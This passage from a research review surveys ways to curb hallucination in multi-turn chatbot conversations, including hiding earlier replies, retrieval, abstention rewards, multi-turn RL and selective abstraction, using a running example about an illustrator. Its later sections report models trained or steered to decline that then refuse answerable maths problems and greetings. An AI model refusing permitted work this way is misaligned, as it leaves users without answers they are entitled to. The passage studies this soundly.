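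So much of the history could be removed partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that didn't depend on anything earlier. The removal hurt replies to genuine follow-ups more. With placeholders, GPT-5.2's replies to those messages won only about 30% of the comparisons.

The judge rated general quality, not fabrication. Separately, another model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found 27 that repeated a false fact from an earlier reply or treated it as true. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages of the same length, all 27 cases disappeared. This suggests that the length of the history didn't cause them, but the result was almost guaranteed, since a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the history. The researchers didn't count new false facts.

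One of their examples is closer to the Brennecke conversation. A user asked GPT-5.2 about a paper on an American car-scrappage scheme. The model correctly replied that it couldn't open the link and described general criticisms of the scheme instead. When the user later supplied the link again and asked for a summary, GPT-5.2 attributed the paper to three economists who hadn't written it. The researchers think the names came from a related paper that the model had drawn on in its first reply. Without its earlier replies in the context, it named no authors.

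Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured both the benefit and the harm of removing a model's earlier replies. They gave five models task instructions a piece at a time, then replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. On tasks with a pass or fail result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Because initial successes were more common than failures, the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

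Some results would have changed on any second attempt, but on 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, removing the replies raised the average score by 36 points more than regenerating the last reply did. Filling the gaps with repeated acknowledgements of roughly the original length made no difference. The effect depended heavily on the task. Scores rose by 22 points when the model had to call software functions and fell by 13 when it had to write code, presumably because it needed to see the program it had already written.

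Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and removed one reply at a time. On average, removal helped at 31.5% of positions, changed nothing at 57.6% and did harm at 10.8%. Knowing how recent a reply was gave almost no help in predicting whether removing it would help, so a developer can't just delete the oldest or newest replies.

Models that answer questions about images or video also do better when they can't see their earlier replies. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that one measure of hallucination was 11.7 percentage points higher for five such models when they could see the earlier dialogue. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that hiding earlier replies throughout a dialogue about a video raised accuracy at the last turn by 6 to 12 points. But these models can still consult the image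 or video when the replies are hidden, while the chatbot has only its memory of Brennecke.

A less drastic method is to let the model choose which parts of the history to keep. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B, its factual score rose from 22.05% to 24.10%, above the 22.91% it scored with no history. Its hallucination score didn't improve (3.12% before, 3.19% after). The model also used fewer tokens per correct fact, 319 instead of 434. Since the factual score penalises padding, some of the gain may come from more concise replies.

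### When the error outlasts the record

Editing the history can backfire if an earlier mistake still has effects outside the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look up values and save them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 tasks after an agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with one of four versions of the history, but the saved grid always contained the error.

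| History given to the new model | Share of the next unfinished entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |
| Error left in, with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Error left in, with a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value, but using it gave worse results than leaving the history unedited. This is likely because the rewrite made the entry look finished, so the new model had no reason to revisit it. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was in other entries.

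The note has an unfair advantage because it supplies the right answer, which a real system may not have. In a further test, a note that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. The note was also a user message, whereas the false version was part of the agent's own record, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling the truth.

In a second experiment, an agent had tried to change a database, and its history contained a message reporting either success or failure. The experiment kept the text the same and varied whether the change had taken place. If it hadn't, a success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. If it had, the same message raised the share from 38% to 49%.

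In a chat, the lasting effect of an error is whatever the user has taken from it. Suppose the user has copied Brennecke's silver medal into an exhibition catalogue. Deleting the medal from the history might stop the chatbot from building on it, but the chatbot would have no reason to withdraw the claim. A note saying that the medal has no source would still allow the chatbot to withdraw it. Pakhomov and colleagues tested false records, though, whereas a placeholder or an accurate summary doesn't claim anything untrue.

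### Giving the model documents

Retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the model's input, produced by far the largest improvement in Chen and colleagues' experiments. When the software searched at every turn, Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score on the final question rose from 17.68% to 41.01%, and its hallucination score fell from 3.82% to 2.01%.

Nearly all of this benefit came from having documents for the final question, rather than from a cleaner history in which earlier replies also drew on documents. Searching only at the final turn gave a factual score of 40.19% and a hallucination score of 2.27%.

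The final questions in that test made sense on their own, so they were easy to use as search queries. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) used conversations written by people, in which many questions depended on earlier turns. For those questions, the top five results from the best search method included 39% of the relevant passages, compared with 52% when a model first rewrote each question to stand alone.

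Documents help less when the question has no answer. When Xie and colleagues let models search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention fell by 7 points. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

Search can still turn a good answer into a bad one. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 answered without search that nobody had ever shown the city to exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

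Whether the models abstained depended heavily on what the search returned. They abstained on only 16 to 20% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99% when every document suggested that there was none. Documents suggesting that a question has no answer are rare, because people seldom write down what nobody knows. An archive is unlikely to record that Brennecke never exhibited, for example, while a search for Leipzig exhibitions in 1891 could return plenty of catalogues. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this rare kind for each question, but average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%.

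Rosenthal and colleagues told their models to say so if the documents didn't contain the answer. Most still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, although DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did fairly well on the unanswerable ones because they often said they didn't know.

Such results depend on correct labels. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found it unreliable to assume, as is common, that a model should abstain if its search found none of the documents marked as relevant. Of the search results labelled this way, 28% contained the answer with their weakest search method and 72% with their strongest, so a test that relies on this assumption would penalise many correct answers. The questions of Xie and colleagues avoid this problem because they are unanswerable whatever the search finds. Those of Rosenthal and colleagues may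 not avoid it, because a question counts as unanswerable if the person who wrote the conversation found no relevant passage.

### Which views the remedies support

| Remedy | View it favours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline | Fourth: models guess by default, and an instruction can partly change that | Some lost correct answers |
| Hiding earlier replies | First or second: something in those replies did harm | Worse answers when the user refers back to them |
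| Summarising or selecting history | First or second, but only weakly | An extra step for the model, with no fall in the hallucination score |
| Adding a correction | None in particular: the model used the note as information | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Retrieval | Fourth: the model lacked the facts and answered anyway | More computation, and less abstention when no answer exists |

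Hiding the model's earlier replies can't distinguish between the first two views, because it removes both the model's claims and the pattern of answering every question. None of the remedies tests the third view, since no one measured how familiar the models were with the subjects.

The studies of hidden replies also don't report results separately for conversations that began with a correct answer.

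## Training models to stop and to decline in mid-conversation

A developer who can retrain a model could try to teach the chatbot to stop once it has said who Tilda Brennecke was and who taught her to draw. Researchers have developed most methods for this on single questions. In a conversation, an answer also affects later answers, and training on single questions ignores that effect.

### From labels to rewards

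Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) published an early version of the idea in *R-Tuning*. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because the training data includes correct answers the model never learned. They asked the model every training question once, then trained it on the questions and correct answers, adding "I am sure" after the answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong.

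The tests covered models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured how well each ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On a broad set of exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9 out of 100, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On another set of factual questions, the gain was under half a point. When those questions came from new subject areas, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1).

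Sorting questions by a single attempt is crude, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The labels also go out of date as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem, since it scores replies that the model writes during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward with three values:

reward = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

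Suppose the chatbot writes four replies to the question about Brennecke's exhibitions, inventing an answer in two and abstaining in the other two. Each invention earns −1 and each abstention earns 0, so the average reward is −0.5. The training algorithm makes replies more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it, so the chatbot becomes more inclined to abstain. If the reward were instead +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, all four replies would score −1 and the chatbot would learn nothing from them.

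If a group of *G* replies contains *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones, its average reward is (*C* − *W*)/*G*. An abstention scores 0, so training encourages it whenever *W* is larger than *C*. The model should therefore learn to abstain when its answer is less than 50% likely to be correct, which is the threshold for a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the averages when the models had to answer from memory, and the abstention rates are calculated as the remainder.

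| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Two-value reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-value reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

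The three-value reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its right answers by about one point, while Qwen's right answers fell by four points. The paper's version of R-Tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all of 256 attempts.

The two rows for reinforcement learning are also the best evidence so far for the fourth view, that training rewards guessing. Earlier comparisons changed the training data along with the reward, or showed only that tests favour guessing. Here the researchers changed the reward for abstaining, and the model that received no reward for it almost entirely stopped abstaining.

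The reward for abstaining also sets the confidence threshold for answering. If an abstention earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In a test where Llama also had search results, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions after training with these rewards. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero works best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives an abstention zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with zero 49.2.

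### Better at declining, or better at answering?

A model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, so a fair comparison has to hold the share of answered questions fixed. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares TruthRL with a simpler method in this way, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. In the simpler method, the model answers every question and separate software withholds any answer with low estimated confidence.

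They split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

error rate = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *r*₀ is the error rate before any change, *c* is the share of questions answered, *A* is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and *D* is the share of declined questions that the model had originally got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and declines 30. It had originally got 24 of those 30 wrong, so *D* is 80%. If training also corrects 5 more errors than it introduces, 11 errors remain and the error rate is 11/70, or 16%. Without those corrections, it would be 16/70, or 23%.

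*D* averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the best confidence estimate in this comparison, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *A*, which averaged 5.07%. Training had therefore improved the model's answers, but the confidence estimate chose which ones to withhold just as well without changing the model.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to give right answers, using a two-value reward, and added a probe that withheld the doubtful ones. At the same share of questions answered, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL is narrow, with 17 wins in 27 comparisons. The larger benefit is practical, because a developer can move the probe's threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different abstention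 rewards barely changed how often it answered in these tests. (In the test by Wei and colleagues, the abstention rate did roughly double.)

In a conversation, this arrangement depends on the probe, and probes trained on single questions mostly failed when Kamiński and colleagues applied them to multi-turn conversations. The software would also have to keep each withheld answer out of the conversation history. Otherwise the chatbot's input for the next reply would include the exhibition it invented, which the user never saw.

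### What a wrong answer costs later

All of these methods score each question as if nothing followed it. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. In a conversation the threshold can be higher, because a wrong answer may lead to errors in the next one.

Suppose there is one more turn, which the chatbot has an 80% chance of getting right. A correct answer or an abstention now leaves that chance unchanged, but a wrong answer lowers it to 50%. The expected score for the next turn is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second. If the chatbot's current answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected totals over both turns are

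answer: *p* × (1 + 0.6) + (1 − *p*) × (−1 + 0) = 2.6*p* − 1

abstain: 0 + 0.6 = 0.6

Answering is better when 2.6*p* − 1 > 0.6, so *p* has to be above 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. A chatbot that is 55% sure of an answer should give it if the conversation is about to end and decline if another question is coming.

More generally, if a wrong answer costs the later turns *d* points in total, the threshold is

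*p* > (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*)

If the same damage affects two later turns, *d* is 1.2 and the threshold is about 69%. With five later turns, the threshold is 80%. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *d* for ordinary follow-ups. It must vary widely, because an error about Brennecke's profession could distort every later answer about her, while one about the price of the book might affect none.

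A correct answer can also change the later turns. If it adds *b* points to them, the threshold becomes (1 + *d*)/(2 + *b* + *d*). With *d* at 0.6, a helpful answer with *b* = 0.2 lowers the threshold to 57%. But if answering sets a pattern, as the second view holds, and the next question has no answer, *b* is negative. A *b* of −0.2 raises the threshold to 67%, even though the answer is correct.

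A developer could imitate the higher threshold in single-question training by raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 1 + *d*. But the chatbot would then be equally cautious on the last question of a conversation, where a mistake can't affect later answers. The developer could instead train on whole conversations, so that the penalty for a mistake matches the damage it does later.

### Rewarding the end of a conversation

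Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on whole conversations, though for a different kind of task. They address what Laban and colleagues (2025) called getting "lost in conversation". A user gives the requirements of a task one piece at a time, and the model produces a full solution before it has all the pieces, then fails to recover when the rest arrive.

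The usual measure is the model's accuracy when the pieces of a task arrive over several turns, divided by its accuracy when they arrive together in one message. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old, averaged 69% and 57% across mathematics, programming, database queries and function calls. When a piece was still missing, the two models detected this in only about a third of cases.

In an invented example, the user asks what the publisher paid for Brennecke's plates. The user adds in a second message that there were 24 plates and in a third that each cost 15 marks, so the correct final answer is 360 marks. In some training conversations, the software leaves out a message such as the one with the price, and the correct final reply is then "Abstain". At every turn, the model reads all of its earlier replies and writes a new one, as it would in real use.

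Only the last reply earns a reward. The reward is 1 if the problem is solvable and the answer is right, or if a piece is missing and the reply contains the word "Abstain", and 0 otherwise. A premature answer at the first turn has no penalty of its own, so it lowers the reward only if it leads to a worse final reply. That reduction is *d* in the formula above.

Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model rarely finishes them with a correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The model first solves complete problems in one turn, and its average reward on these becomes the baseline. It then gets problems split into two pieces. When its average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, it moves on to three pieces, and so on up to five. In the last stage, the number of pieces varies at random. By default, 10% of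 the multi-turn conversations are missing a piece.

After this training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its one-message accuracy when instructions came piecemeal, up from 62.6%, and abstained in 73.4% of cases where a piece was missing, up from 33.5%. In mathematics, its accuracy with piecemeal instructions rose from 72.8% to 82.2%, while its accuracy on complete problems fell slightly, from 88.4% to 87.2%. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro raised abstention to 49.0% but left retained accuracy almost unchanged at 62.7%. The training problems were all mathematics and programming, yet the model also improved on database queries and function calls.

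When training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues varied the share of conversations with a missing piece and found that it mattered a great deal.

| Training conversations with a missing piece | Accuracy retained with piecemeal instructions | Abstention when a piece was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
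| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When none of the training problems had missing pieces, the model got better at solving problems but worse at detecting the ones it couldn't solve, again as the fourth view predicts. When half of the training problems had missing pieces, it abstained on almost everything.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a share *m* of the conversations lack a piece of the problem and the model solves a share *s* of the others. Always abstaining then earns an average of *m* points per conversation, and always answering earns (1 − *m*) × *s*, so always abstaining is better once *m* exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 44.4% of the mathematics problems that came in pieces, which puts the threshold at about 31%. The retained accuracy drops sharply near that share. A model that can tell complete problems from incomplete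 ones earns more than one that always abstains or always answers, but a weak model may end up always abstaining before it learns to tell them apart.

The main limitation in applying these results to the question about Brennecke's exhibitions is that the conversation itself showed that a piece was missing, as in the test of probes by Kamiński and colleagues. The software could also score every abstention because it had withheld the piece itself. To score an abstention about an obscure fact, a researcher would have to establish whether the model can recall that fact, perhaps by asking the question many times in fresh conversations. Li and colleagues leave factual questions to future work, and none of the other training methods described here uses factual follow-ups.

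### Planting mistakes in the history

Nam and colleagues, whose comparison of user and model errors appeared earlier, also tried to remove the effect through training. They inserted wrong answers into the training conversations, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestion, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and social situations, and compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions without the inserted answers.

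They report that accuracy was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning when the test history contained three wrong replies under the model's name, and 60% higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. These are relative gains. Averaged over the six tests and three models, accuracy was 56% instead of 41% in the first case and 52% instead of 33% in the second. (The first pair of averages gives a gain of 38%, somewhat below the reported figure.)

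Individual results varied widely around the averages. On one test of social reasoning, Gemma-2-2B's score after three wrong replies rose from 0% to 57%. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on average in logical reasoning. The training can also teach something narrower than good judgement. On graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that had learned only to avoid the answer in the history, and otherwise guessed, would score 33%. Gemma-2-2B scored 34%, compared with 4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

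A model trained to avoid its earlier answers would do worse when its first answer was correct. The chatbot should doubt a planted claim that Brennecke was a sculptor, but keep building on its correct statement that she drew plants. The main results cover only histories with mistakes, so they don't show whether the trained models still made good use of correct histories. A safer training mixture would include both kinds of history, along with unanswerable questions and a reward for declining to answer them.

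Nam and colleagues also warn that the gains may not carry over when a model makes several attempts of its own at a problem. A model that ignores a planted mistake returns to the accuracy it would have had without the mistake. If the model made the mistake itself because the problem was too hard, that accuracy may be low.

### Saying less in a long reply

Withholding a whole reply makes little sense when most of it is right. If the user asks the chatbot to say everything it can about Brennecke, it should mention the plates and the lithographer father and leave out the silver medal. The crudest way to do this is to end the reply before it reaches the medal.

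Spataru and colleagues measured how Llama 2 biographies drift from correct facts to incorrect ones, and tested several stopping rules that need no training. One rule ends the text as soon as the end-of-sequence token is among the model's five or ten most likely next tokens, even if another token is more likely. Another compares each sentence with three more biographies of the same person by the same model, and stops when a sentence matches them much less well than the first sentence did. This comparison can help detect invented details because they tend to differ from one attempt to the next.

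| Where the text ends | Facts per biography | Share of facts that are correct | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 43.9 | 44.6% | all |
| End token among the 5 likeliest | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| End token among the 10 likeliest | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Sentence matches the other attempts poorly | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| Ideal point, chosen with knowledge of the errors | 10 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

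Comparing attempts worked much better than the end token at similar lengths, but used about ten times as much computation. The ideal stopping point is the drift point described earlier, and stopping there removed 92% of the wrong facts. But early stopping does little for a direct follow-up, such as where Brennecke exhibited, because the invented fact is likely to be in the first sentence.

A model can instead learn to filter its own claims. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable. To make the training examples, they split each step into claims, checked these with a search engine and labelled the step by the share of claims that the evidence supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using only information from the reliable steps. The models learned to produce both the labels and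 the shorter answers, and some small models received further training guided by a stronger model.

The researchers scored answers on the share of their claims that were supported and on the number of supported claims, up to a target for the subject. On five tests of long answers, the average score rose from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores rose more on biographies, the closest match to Brennecke, from 39.9 to 49.6 for Qwen and from 48.2 to 61.1 for Llama.

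A comparison method that trains models to abstain scored only 30.2 with Qwen3-8B and 24.2 with Llama. These scores are low partly because the measure gives zero to any reply with no supported claims, so a justified "I don't know" scores the same as an entirely fabricated answer. But a model can usually say something true in response to a question that calls for a long answer, and it leaves that information out when it declines outright.

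Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, proposed a middle course called selective abstraction. After a model writes a reply, it splits the text into separate claims and rates its confidence in each. If a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, rates those too, and keeps the most specific version that passes. If none passes, it drops the claim. It then rewrites the remaining claims as connected text. The method runs at inference time and requires no retraining.

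Tests on five models, using two sets of long factual answers, compared error rates across different amounts of retained information. Making doubtful claims vaguer improved the overall trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 35.6% compared with deleting them. It also outperformed six other methods, including asking the model to revise its own text.

For Brennecke, the chatbot's series might look like this, with invented confidence ratings:

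| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| She exhibited eleven watercolours in Leipzig in 1891 | 10% |
| She exhibited in Leipzig in the 1890s | 20% |
| She exhibited in Germany | 50% |
| She exhibited her work | 65% |

With a threshold of 60%, the chatbot would say that she exhibited her work. This is more likely to be true than the first claim, because many illustrators did exhibit, but the chatbot has no more evidence for it and is still guessing. Selective abstraction works best when the model has learned a fact roughly, for example that an event took place in the late 1880s. When it has learned nothing, the honest choice is to drop the claim, but it will do so only if its stated confidence is below the threshold for every version in the series, including the vaguest.

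### When declining spreads too far

Training a model to decline some questions can make it decline others that it could easily answer. Wei and colleagues took models trained on factual questions and gave them school mathematics problems. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, although it had solved 83.0% before that training. The model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning had apparently taught the model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar kinds of question. TruthRL compared the result of declining with the results of the model's own answers during training, which may explain why it avoided this effect.

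Steering can overshoot in the same way. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, derived a direction in activation space from three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, those with false premises, and impossible mathematics problems. They then added this direction to the activations of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

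With steering, the models abstained on 88–98% of questions in new subjective, ambiguous and time-sensitive sets, compared with 0–44% without it. But steering also raised the abstention rate on 50 possible opening remarks in a chat from 8–14% to 64–90%. Steering with the same strength in a random direction gave a rate of 4–10% on these remarks. Llama 3.1 normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying it was there to help, but with steering it said there was no earlier conversation or context.

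An ordinary conversation has many such turns. Between the questions about Brennecke's teacher and her exhibitions, the user might say thanks, ask for a shorter version or mention a trip to the Harz, and none of these gives the chatbot a reason to decline. To apply the steering only at the question about exhibitions, a developer would need a reliable signal at that turn that the model has no support for an answer.
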